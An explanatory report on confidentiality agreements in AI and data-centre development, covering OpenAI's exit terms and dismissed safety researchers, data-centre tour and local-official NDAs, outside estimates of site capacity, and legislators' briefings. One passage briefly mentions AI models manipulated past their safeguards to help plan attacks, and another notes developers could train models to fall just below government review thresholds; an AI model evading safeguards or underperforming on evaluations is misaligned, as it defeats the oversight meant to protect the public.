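The best-known example is OpenAI's exit agreements, which put departing employees' vested equity at risk. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign even though the equity made up most of his family's wealth. After Piper's report in May 2024, Altman apologised. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where these were mutual. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

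The release let former employees criticise OpenAI again, but it didn't lift their ordinary duty of confidentiality. A former researcher could now say she considered the company reckless. If her reason was an unpublished test result, she still couldn't disclose it, except in the limited reports to officials that whistleblower laws protect.

A dispute in 2026 concerned what current employees could tell the evaluator METR. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute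 this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to METR could still send it a file she isn't allowed to share, and a company could enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have criticised it. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need the messages, the policy as it stood when the researchers sent them, and records of how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same. OpenAI has good reason not to publish messages that contain sensitive information. METR presumably knows what it received from Korbak, but its own agreement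 with OpenAI may prevent it from saying.

Whatever the truth, other employees may now be more careful with evaluators. The agreements OpenAI signed five weeks later include discussions with its researchers and engineers, which will be less useful if staff aren't sure what they may say. A short written rule would help, such as one allowing employees to answer any question within the agreed scope of an evaluation without fear of discipline.

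Google DeepMind researchers have petitioned their managers to remove a contract clause so that they can speak publicly about the dangers of AI, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on a *Washington Post* story of 3 November 2026. The headline calls the clause an NDA, but the article describes a non-disparagement agreement that continues after employment ends. Google told the *Post* that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. Google has begun removing the clause from new contracts but hasn't changed the old ones.

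One anonymous employee suggested that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Google may just have been slow to update old paperwork. But if it doesn't intend to enforce the clause, it loses nothing by releasing everyone in writing, as OpenAI mostly did in 2024. A cautious employee can't rely on a spokesperson's statement to a newspaper, since Google's management could change its mind. Like OpenAI's, the release would let researchers give their opinions but not disclose confidential test results.

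### When outsiders don't know who has signed

Suppose ten former employees know how a company obtained a striking result, and readers think there is an even chance something is seriously wrong with it. If something is wrong, each person who is free to speak has a 30% chance of doing so, independently of the others. If nothing is wrong, nobody complains. After a year, none of the ten has spoken.

If k of the ten are free to speak, the chance that a real problem would produce this silence is 0.7ᵏ. The chance that there is a problem, given the silence, is then 0.7ᵏ / (1 + 0.7ᵏ):

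| People free to speak | Chance of silence if there is a problem | Chance of a problem, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | 49% | 33% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

A reader who believes that all ten colleagues are free to speak will conclude that the result is almost certainly sound. If eight of them have actually signed confidentiality agreements that keep them quiet, she should still think there is a one-in-three chance of a problem. The figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but she would make the same kind of error with other numbers. She treats the group's silence as stronger evidence than it is, and the error grows with the number of people who have secretly signed.

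Secret agreements also hurt companies that have nothing to hide. Once readers know such agreements exist, they may discount everyone's silence, including that of people who are free to speak and have no complaint. After OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses in 2024, except where the clause was mutual, an outsider couldn't tell whether a particular former employee was quiet because she was content or because she had a mutual clause.

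A company can fix much of this without revealing any technical information. It can publish the standard text of its employment and exit agreements, say how many people have signed different terms, and let anyone who has signed an agreement say so. Readers would then know roughly how much weight to give to the silence of people who have worked there.

A company and an evaluator can also announce a project at the start, as medical researchers register a trial, so that outsiders can notice if no report appears. If they don't announce it, the evaluator can leave without outsiders knowing. Apollo has already announced that it will publish two reports on OpenAI, so readers will know if one is missing.

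## Data-centre tours and site agreements

An embedded evaluator may spend months with a company's records and staff, while a visitor to one of its data centres usually gets a few hours. From outside, she can see the size of the halls, the cooling equipment, the backup generators and the substation that connects the site to the grid. If the company lets her into a server hall, she can also count racks, the closet-sized cabinets that hold the chips. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips, so if the company says a building contains 50,000 of them, she should find about 700 racks.

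A visitor to a data centre cannot see what the chips are computing. The same racks could be training a model, answering customers' questions or searching for a proof. Someone who toured OpenAI's data centres in the first week of September 2026 could not have told that any of the chips were working on the Navier–Stokes problem. A tour can therefore support a claim about a company's computing capacity, but not about a scientific result.

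### What visitors sign

In Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026), Amy Harder writes that some companies refused her a tour. Others required an NDA to enter a campus, and server halls were typically off-limits. Digital Realty, a large data-centre operator, let her photograph its "innovation lab" in Virginia and tour a campus under construction nearby. She concluded that companies could show the public how these facilities work without revealing secrets.

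However, Digital Realty built the lab partly to show to visitors. Harder saw a rack there worth about $1 million, but that doesn't show how many the company has elsewhere. She learned more about capacity from outside, where she counted almost 40 diesel generators attached to one building.

Few companies publish the agreements that visitors sign, but Switch, which rents out data-centre space, does. Its *Access Agreement* applies to "all entrants", and its *Request a Data Center Tour* lists press and community members among those who can apply. Visitors promise, for themselves and their employers, not to disclose technical information, data-centre designs or customers' identities to any third party. They may make "general comments" on social media but may not take or post pictures. The agreement sets no end date and omits the usual exception for information that is already public. Switch attaches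 similar terms even to its virtual tour.

Visitors also agree to use what they learn only in "contemplating a business relationship with Switch". An engineer therefore couldn't use her visit to check whether the site matched its advertised capacity. Switch may offer reporters different terms, but it asks every visitor to submit this form.

Confidentiality agreements have covered data-centre tours since at least 2007, when Google let journalists from a local newspaper into its data centre in The Dalles, Oregon. Miller noted in *Inside Google's Oregon Data Center* (2007) that their account gave little technical information, partly because the editors had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

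A tour can also be private without an NDA. CityView's *Fayetteville City Council tours data centers without telling the public* describes a trip that six members of a ten-member North Carolina council made in June 2026, while they were considering a moratorium on data centres. The first company they visited refused to admit reporters. All six councillors went in, but one soon stepped outside, which left too few for a quorum, so the state's open-meetings law didn't apply. CityView doesn't mention an NDA, and as he left, another councillor told reporters what he had learned. But the data centre he had seen was about 500 square feet, while a developer was proposing one of 2.28 million square feet nearby.

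### How common site agreements are

Much more is public about the agreements that developers ask officials and landowners to sign before discussing a proposed site. These are separate contracts, so they aren't a guide to what visitors sign.

Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and Viktor Newby, a student, sent public-records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre. The University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of the 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data-centre company. The survey counted localities, so a county with six projects and one NDA would count only once. It therefore doesn't show what share of projects involved an NDA, although news stories sometimes describe the 31 as projects.

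*How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of more than 30 data-centre proposals in 14 states. For most of the proposals, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. Bonds told NBC that his own figure was probably low because some localities may not classify an NDA as a public record.

Neither figure is a national rate, because Bonds and Newby studied one state and NBC doesn't describe its proposals as a random sample. In Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), officials from several areas say they have never signed an NDA with a data-centre company. They include the mayor of Cheyenne, whose area has ten active data centres and nine more in planning. But he had signed an NDA with the local economic development group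 as a member of its board, so a developer's plans could still be confidential there.

The agreements often cover the facts that an outsider would need to check a claim about a site. *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* (Uphaus, 2024) lists these facts as the size of the development, its energy and water demands, and sometimes the company's name. According to Kainz, many agreements also require officials to warn the company about a records request. The agreements can bind people who don't know about them. Matt Heinz, a county supervisor in Arizona, said he didn't learn that an NDA covered him until a developer's spokesperson accused him of violating it.

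### Developers' reasons

Besides the legal reasons for NDAs, developers have a straightforward financial one. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Huangpu that land prices can change once people know which company is looking at a site. In Kentucky, men who wouldn't name their client offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres, 35 times what he had paid for the land in 1988. He would probably have asked for more if he had known which "Fortune 100 company" wanted it. (In fact, he refused to sell at any price.)

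Developers also don't want rivals to learn how much computing capacity they will have in two years. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, says NDAs make companies more willing to share information and bring more people into the discussions. That may well be true for officials, but it doesn't help residents until someone can tell them what was said.

These reasons apply mainly to the early stages of a project. The concern about land prices ends once the developer has bought the land, and rivals can estimate the site's capacity once its cooling equipment is in place. Another common reason, avoiding public controversy, has little to do with protecting secrets. Tyler McHugh, who runs the Kentucky county's industrial development authority, told Kainz that if he revealed what he knew, it would become "a huge mess" on Facebook and companies would stay away.

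Some developers can evidently manage without NDAs. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* reports that Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments, making it the first major technology company to do so.

### Boyce, Louisiana

Applied Digital, a developer based in Dallas, is building a $3.6 billion campus near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people. Its first phase will draw 300 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day. According to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs. The project appeared in the contracts as "Lightning" or "Pixel". The board approved it with little discussion at a public meeting in April 2026, and the state announced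 it in May.

At a town hall in June, officials and company representatives said a third party had studied the environmental impact and found it negligible. They also said they wouldn't release the study. Residents therefore had no way to check which effects the study had measured, or its assumptions about the site's water and power use.

Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said his company uses NDAs mainly because of securities law but admitted that the practice "just feels sneaky to people". Securities law doesn't easily explain why the study was still secret in June, after the state had announced the project.

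Officials in West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, handled a $10 billion data centre without NDAs. They posted the power and water agreements, the land appraisals and the signed contract on the parish website. Residents still worry about noise and water, but they can read the terms. The parish president, Kenny Havard, thinks an NDA is necessary only if a company is going to "share some proprietary information".

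### The Meta–Entergy power contract

For Hyperion, Meta's much larger campus in north-eastern Louisiana, the main secret was the price of electricity. Under a contract with Meta, the power company Entergy agreed to build three gas-fired plants totalling 2,262 MW, equal to about a fifth of its existing supply in the state. AP's *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions* reports that the new infrastructure would cost more than $3 billion and that NDAs concealed how much of this Meta would pay. Members of the state's Public Service Commission, who reviewed the contract but couldn't reveal its details, approved the plan in August 2025. Entergy and the state's economic development agency said such NDAs were standard for protecting sensitive commercial data.

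Consumer groups had tried and failed to make Meta testify under oath and face cross-examination. The five commissioners reviewed the plan confidentially. Davante Lewis, the only one to vote against it, said after the vote that he still didn't know how much electricity the site would use.

The public also heard conflicting accounts of who would pay. Logan Burke, director of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, said that Meta would fund about half the cost of building the plants, over 15 years, but not their operation or maintenance. The plants should last 30 years. Entergy says its later agreement with Meta reflects its commitment to making large customers pay their full cost of service. Both could be right if "cost of service" excludes costs after Meta's contract ends, but outsiders would need to see the contract to find out.

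*Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) reports that Meta made a later agreement, in March 2026, to pay for seven more plants. *Meta wants to keep Hyperion data center details protected* (Muller, 2026) reports that in July a judge ordered Meta to give consumer and environmental groups records supporting its statements on jobs, local investment and electricity needs. Meta appealed to the commission, arguing that the records were trade secrets. It has a reasonable case for protecting a detailed forecast of its computing needs. Rivals would learn much less from a total for the site's expected electricity use, especially since the size of the first three plants is already public.

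### Checking a site from outside

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a data centre's physical capacity without a tour or a contract. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large sites by combining satellite images, permits, utility documents and company statements, as its *Methodology* explains. In a satellite image, an analyst can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substation. Older images show when builders cleared the land and put the roof on.

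Satellite images can reveal inaccurate announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and in August part of the building still had no visible steel. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

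Outsiders can also compare images of a site with its permits. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although the Federation says xAI's permits covered only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October 2025 shows 12.

Permits often give more information about future plans than images do. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air-quality permit that states how many there will be and how powerful. Utility filings can reveal a project that officials have promised not to discuss. In the Kentucky county where the farmer refused to sell, a power cooperative's records mentioned a "2.2 gigawatt data center load".

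But a determined developer can keep many public documents vague. Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?* describes a project in Hermantown that reached the permitting stage with its power use, water use and eventual user still secret. Epoch AI also warns that plans change, and that backup generators at the largest AI sites increasingly cover only part of the peak load.

### From megawatts to chips

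To estimate a data centre's power use, Epoch AI usually starts with cooling, because nearly all the electricity becomes heat. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

Most estimates are less accurate than this. Epoch AI's figures fell between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find, but it had adjusted its model to fit those values, so errors at new sites could be larger. Further analysis by Epoch suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power, the power that computers and networking equipment use, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Basic mistakes can cause much larger errors, as when its analysts mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at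 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

The next step is to convert power into chips. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas for OpenAI, can draw 147 MW. Suppose a building contains only Nvidia's GB200 racks, whose chips use up to 1.2 kilowatts (kW) each:

1. Some of the power goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's usual assumption for a site like this is that total power is 1.4 times IT power, so IT power is 147 / 1.4 = 105 MW.
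2. Each chip also needs processors, memory and networking equipment around it. Epoch AI's figure for this overhead is 1.74, so each chip accounts for 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.09 kW.
3. The building can therefore run about 105,000 / 2.09, or roughly 50,000 chips.

Other reasonable assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption changed | IT power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 MW | 50,000 |
| Total power is 139 MW, the lowest of Epoch AI's six estimates | 99 MW | 48,000 |
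| Total power is 190 MW, the highest of the six | 136 MW | 65,000 |
| Total power is only 1.2 times IT power | 122.5 MW | 59,000 |
| IT power is too high by a factor of 1.4 | 75 MW | 36,000 |
| IT power is too low by a factor of 1.4 | 147 MW | 70,000 |

The estimate is about 50,000 chips, and probably between 36,000 and 70,000. It isn't a fully independent check of the companies' claims, because Epoch AI based its 147 MW figure partly on their statements.

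The range would be wider still if the type of chip were unknown. xAI said Colossus had 200,000 chips, and the local utility had agreed to supply 300 MW. By the method above, 300 MW would power only about 103,000 GB200 chips. xAI's figure could still be accurate, because older chips use less power and the site also had its own gas turbines. But someone who assumed the wrong chip and overlooked the turbines could have accused xAI of making up about half of its chips.

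Newer chips also do more work with each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 199,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. By late 2028, it projects 395 MW, an increase of two-thirds, and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s, about four and a half times the current capacity.

### Claims about training, energy and water

Outsiders can use estimates like these to rule out some claims about how much computing a company used to train a model. At its theoretical peak, a GB200 chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Running continuously for 90 days, 50,000 of these chips could perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations, and 70,000 could perform at most 2.7 × 10²⁷. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so outsiders could safely reject a claim that a company had performed 10²⁸ operations in one such building in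 90 days.

Outsiders can't reject a company's claim about a training run if the company hasn't said where it trained the model. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and it often can't tell which company is renting a known site. Even if a building was large enough for a particular training run, that doesn't prove the run happened. Smaller projects can't be detected from outside. The computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars, whereas Epoch AI estimates that a single Abilene building and its equipment cost about $4 billion.

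Outsiders can estimate the most energy a site could use. A building that draws 147 MW all year consumes about 1.3 terawatt-hours, and a half-empty one consumes much less. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to see whether a site is operating, but only the electricity meter records the actual total. Once the cooling equipment is in place in Boyce, residents should be able to tell whether the first phase is closer to 300 MW or 600 MW, but a photograph won't show what the company pays for its power.

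Claims about water are harder to test. Outsiders can often check a promise not to build cooling towers, which evaporate water and are easy to see from above. Applied Digital's promise of a "closed-loop system" in Boyce is less specific, because the water that cools the chips can circulate in a sealed loop while a separate system evaporates water to carry the heat away. Residents could look for cooling towers, but they would need the site's water bills to learn how much water it used in a dry month.

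Even an official figure for water can mislead. The permit for the Omaha building lists a flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, but most of that water recirculates, and the flow alone doesn't show how much the towers lose.

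## Confidential briefings for legislators

Legislators who vote on AI laws and data-centre subsidies often hear companies' claims in closed meetings. Suppose a company tells a congresswoman that its unreleased model can find ways to shut down power stations, and asks her to support a bill on AI security. She would like to ask a computer scientist whether the claim is plausible, question the company about it at a hearing, and explain her vote to her constituents. Whether she can do these things depends on why the meeting was closed.

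### Three kinds of closed briefing

If a legislator signs a company's NDA for a briefing, that private contract limits what she can say. If the government has classified the information, she can share it only with people who have clearance. Other confidential briefings only exclude the press and keep no public record, and she is free to repeat everything she hears in them.

| Type of briefing | Ask an outside expert? | Question the company at a hearing? | Tell voters? |
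|---|---|---|---|
| Private NDA | Usually only with the company's permission | Yes, in Congress, whatever the contract says | Yes, in a speech in Congress; a newsletter or interview could breach the contract |
| Classified | Only someone with clearance and an official need to know | Normally only in a closed session | Only what the government has released |
| Unrecorded | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An unrecorded meeting gives a legislator the most freedom but the weakest evidence. If the company later says she misunderstood, she has no transcript to prove otherwise. The company also faces less legal risk if it exaggerates. Lying to a congressional committee during an authorised investigation or review is a federal crime, but an informal conversation may not count as either. She can solve most of these problems by asking the company to put its claim in writing or repeat it at a hearing under oath.

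### The Speech or Debate Clause

Under the Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either house. The clause protects them from lawsuits as well as prosecution, but only for legislative acts, such as speeches in the chamber, votes and committee work.

Senator William Proxmire mocked federal funding for Ronald Hutchinson's studies of aggression in monkeys, and Hutchinson sued him for defamation. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected a speech in the Senate but not the newsletters and press releases in which Proxmire repeated his criticism.

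The congresswoman could therefore say at a hearing that she doubts the company's claim about power stations, and give her reasons, without risking a lawsuit. If she emailed the same words to her constituents, the company could sue her for breach of contract. Signing the NDA probably doesn't waive her protection at the hearing. In *United States v. Helstoski* (1979), the Court said that a waiver, if possible at all, would require an "explicit and unequivocal renunciation".

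The Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress who reveal classified information as part of their legislative work. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging private publication. The House and Senate can still discipline their members for such disclosures.

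It is less clear whether the clause would let the congresswoman consult an expert. *Gravel* protects aides who help with legislative acts, so she could safely discuss the claim with a computer scientist on her committee's staff. Sending the company's slides to a professor would be riskier, because courts have disagreed about when informal fact-finding counts as a legislative act. The professor could also be liable under trade-secret law.

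A congressional committee can avoid the problem by subpoenaing the evidence, since a private NDA doesn't excuse a company from complying. But a subpoena usually requires the support of the chair or a majority of the committee, and a member of the minority party may have neither.

The federal clause doesn't cover state legislators. Most state constitutions have a similar rule, but it doesn't protect governors or mayors.

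### The Louisiana agreements

The best public evidence about legislators' NDAs comes from Louisiana, where the Gulf States Newsroom (a group of public radio stations) and the non-profit Type Investigations obtained the agreements through records requests. The agreements concern industrial projects, not scientific results, but a company could use the same sort of terms for a research briefing.

Louisiana officials sign two types of confidentiality agreement. One covers a single project and expires when the state announces it. The other, called a "general NDA", applies to any of the state economic development agency's projects and can last for a legislator's whole term. The agency's standard agreement covers technical, financial and business information about a prospective company, including its name, and officials refer to projects by code names such as "Project Gondor".

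Companies often add their own agreements for larger projects. Meta required everyone in the negotiations over Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, to sign one. Governor Jeff Landry signed his in April 2024 with Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary. According to WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026), it covers pricing, proposed terms, and the existence of the talks and of the agreement itself. Neither side may make a public statement about the relationship without the other's written approval. These duties last for five years after the relationship ends, and indefinitely for trade secrets.

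Landry's agreement allows disclosures that public-records law requires, but he must first try to limit them and seek a court order protecting the information. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, told WRKF that this "turns public record laws on their head", because the state would have to take people to court for asking to see its records. The reporters got the agreement about two years after Landry signed it, with the company's name blacked out.

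By June 2026, at least 54 elected officials had signed NDAs with the state agency. Type Investigations reports that they included the leaders of both legislative chambers, 77% of the state Senate and 13% of the House. Many of those with general NDAs sit on committees that discuss legislation that could benefit the secret projects. Susan Bourgeois, who heads the agency, said they wouldn't be able to discuss its projects if asked about them at the legislature. Louisiana's constitution protects what legislators say in either house, so a court might refuse to punish one who answered, but legislators who accept Bourgeois's account will still keep quiet.

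In November 2025, Abigail Whittington, a Shreveport resident, heard that a data centre might be coming and asked her mayor and several state legislators about it. None of them answered her, because they had all signed NDAs. She found out in February, when Governor Jeff Landry announced that Amazon was building a $12 billion project there. Danny McCormick, a state representative whose district includes part of the site, had not signed an NDA and said he hadn't known about the project either.

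Bourgeois defends the agreements by saying they let her agency tell more officials about a project early. "We use NDAs to be more forthcoming," she said. She may be partly right. No elected official signed an NDA with the agency during the previous governor's last four years, but legislators may have heard less about its projects then. But Shreveport's mayor, Tom Arceneaux, said he had taken part in other business discussions without signing anything, so at least some companies will talk to officials who are free to speak.

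Bourgeois also said that communities which don't want data centres should pass zoning rules before anyone proposes one. A town that has never heard of a 300-megawatt data centre can hardly be expected to do that. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, objects that the public learns about a project only when there is nothing left to negotiate. He adds that secrecy weakens the state's negotiating position, because officials can't find out what the company has offered elsewhere.

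Meta told Type Investigations that it uses confidentiality agreements to prevent speculation about projects that may never be built. The company said that once a project advances, it doesn't stop officials from disclosing the data centre's location or discussing its environmental effects. But the agreement that Landry's press secretary signed with Meta forbids her to comment on "any information, public or otherwise, concerning Meta or its business" without the company's written permission. The clause lacks the usual exception for public information, though Meta may never enforce it that broadly.

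### Julia Letlow's agreement and share purchases

Julia Letlow, who represents north-eastern Louisiana in Congress, signed the same Meta agreement as Landry in June 2024. Within months, she began buying shares in Meta and in Nvidia, which makes the chips in Meta's data centres. WBHM's *Rep. Julia Letlow bought Meta stock after signing an NDA* (2026) reports that she made four Meta transactions and two Nvidia transactions, worth about $6,000 to $90,000 in total. She continued trading after speaking at Hyperion's public launch that winter, and sold her last Meta shares in July 2025. She missed the STOCK Act's 45-day deadline for disclosing the trades. The Act also bars members of Congress from trading on non-public information they learn through their position.

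Her spokesman, Matt Smith, said she had no role in directing the trades and didn't know about them at the time. He also said the NDA covered only "preliminary business information", although it covers prices, proposed terms and its own existence.

The dates alone don't show that Letlow used confidential information. The six trades were among 210 that she reported late, which fits Smith's account that someone else managed her portfolio and makes it less likely that she singled out Meta. Robert Hogan, a political scientist at Louisiana State University, said such explanations are hard to verify. An investigator would need to know what Meta told her and when, and what she said to her broker.

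Until reporters obtained the agreement, the public had no reason to ask about the timing of Letlow's trades. Kedric Payne, a former congressional ethics lawyer, questioned why a member of Congress needed an NDA for a state project, and said she could explain why without breaching it. In July 2026, the House passed a bill, with Letlow's support, that would ban members from buying shares. The bill would prevent similar conflicts of interest, but legislators could still sign secret agreements.

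### Classified briefings on AI models

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, the briefings covered new models with advanced hacking abilities, the danger to critical infrastructure, and a memo in which the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings for House and Senate committees that week, and one for the White House.

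Axios doesn't say which parts of the briefings were classified. Describing a company's test result in a secure room doesn't make the result classified. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. Anthropic could therefore have repeated many of its own findings in public after the briefings. The committee's staff would have had to be more careful, since a slide might combine the company's results with intelligence about foreign hackers.

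National security can justify secrecy that commercial interests can't, because a leak can harm people who had no part in any agreement between the company and Congress. For example, if someone leaks an unpatched flaw in a power station's software, people could lose their electricity.

But this reason applies only to details that would help an attacker, so the committee could safely tell the public whether government specialists had tested a company's claim and whether they agreed with it. Some government scientists have the necessary clearance and don't work for the company, so Congress has access to such specialists. A classified briefing can therefore lead to a better check than a briefing under a private NDA, although the government decides whether to release the result.

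Members of the same committee spoke much more freely about another briefing that month, on AI models manipulated to bypass their safeguards. They had seen how such models could help a person plan a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger told reporters that it was "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles said that most of it was "readily off the shelf". Their alarm is weak evidence about how much the models add to what a criminal could find with a search engine. But Ogles's remark gave outside researchers a claim they could check by obtaining the same tools and testing them.

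The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, has also held private roundtables with technology and AI executives. Axios does not indicate that these were classified or that anyone had to sign an NDA, but outsiders don't know what the executives claimed unless a participant describes the meetings.

### The government's unpublished testing framework

On 4 August 2026, leading AI companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for government reviews of their most advanced models. The government doesn't plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the framework's terms, based on press reports and unnamed sources.

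A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment that logs access and limits use by the company's staff. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one of Nolan's sources said it didn't clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

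Under the presidential order behind the framework, issued in June, the process for deciding which models the framework covers may be classified. Parts of that process probably should be, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to fall just short of the threshold, and questions about weapons could be dangerous in themselves. But these concerns don't explain why the public can't see the general definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access.

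When a company announces that the government reviewed its new model before release, outsiders can't tell whether the review included a month of attempts to make the model design a pathogen or only a few days of routine questions. Legislators need this information too, because they are considering bills that would replace the voluntary framework with a legal one. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored one of those bills, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, also dislikes the secrecy, but because he fears that the reviews will become an arbitrary licensing system.

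### Bans and limits on officials' NDAs

Most attempts to stop officials from signing NDAs are about data centres and wouldn't affect a briefing on a scientific result.

The *No Data Center NDAs Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Tom Barrett drafted in August, would bar members of Congress from signing an NDA in return for information about planning or developing a data centre. It would have covered Letlow's agreement with Meta. It wouldn't cover congressional staff or NDAs about what a model can do. The draft has no provision making a forbidden agreement void, and it leaves the detailed rules to each chamber's ethics committee.

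Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle on 30 September about their nondisclosure agreements with local officials. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Probes Big Tech’s Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2026) says he asked about hidden subsidies and exemptions from tax, environmental and zoning laws. On 7 December, he sent questions to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about projects in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Common Dreams' *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (2026). As a member of the minority, Raskin can't force the companies to answer, but that may change in January because the Democrats won November's midterm elections.

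On 2 October, Amazon said it had stopped using NDAs with government agencies for data-centre projects. Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026) notes that Amazon hasn't said whether it has released agencies from agreements they had already signed. Later that month, Google, Meta and Microsoft joined Amazon in promising less secrecy. *'It's impossible to build without them'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a campaigner in rural Pennsylvania who called the companies' commitments "propaganda". WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) describes further pledges in November, after the station had uncovered NDAs in Georgia. Campaigners still want laws because companies can withdraw their pledges at any time.

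In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order on 18 August that bans NDAs for data-centre projects. According to MeriTalk, the ban applies only to agencies under the governor's jurisdiction, although the announcement by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (2026) makes it sound general. State legislators and county commissioners can therefore still sign such NDAs. When Spotlight PA (2026) reported on the issue that month, the state House had passed at least one bill against them, but the Senate had not yet considered it.

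Miller (2026), in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, found similar bills in more than a dozen states in August, which business groups strongly opposed. Only Delaware's had passed a legislature. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would stop state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that hide information about data centres of 100 megawatts or more. LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026) records a vote of 37 to 3 in the state House on 24 June. The bill's summary doesn't mention individual legislators, so the law might not prevent a senator from signing the kind of agreement used in Louisiana.

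A bill in North Dakota would punish the company instead of the official. A developer that signed an NDA with an agency couldn't get a permit or zoning change from that agency, and could lose a permit it already had. The bill covers industrial projects generally. Governor Kelly Armstrong objected that the state-owned Bank of North Dakota could sign an NDA with a farm seeking a loan but not with an ethanol plant (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*). He supported an amendment to allow NDAs for information that state law already keeps confidential. That would meet his objection, but companies might then try to fit more of their plans into the existing exemptions. Legislators took up the bill in a special session in September.

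Pima County, Arizona, allows NDAs, but they all expire 90 days before a county body votes on a project, and the county must then disclose the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. A developer can still buy land quietly, and residents have three months before the vote to find an engineer who can check the developer's claims about water or electricity.

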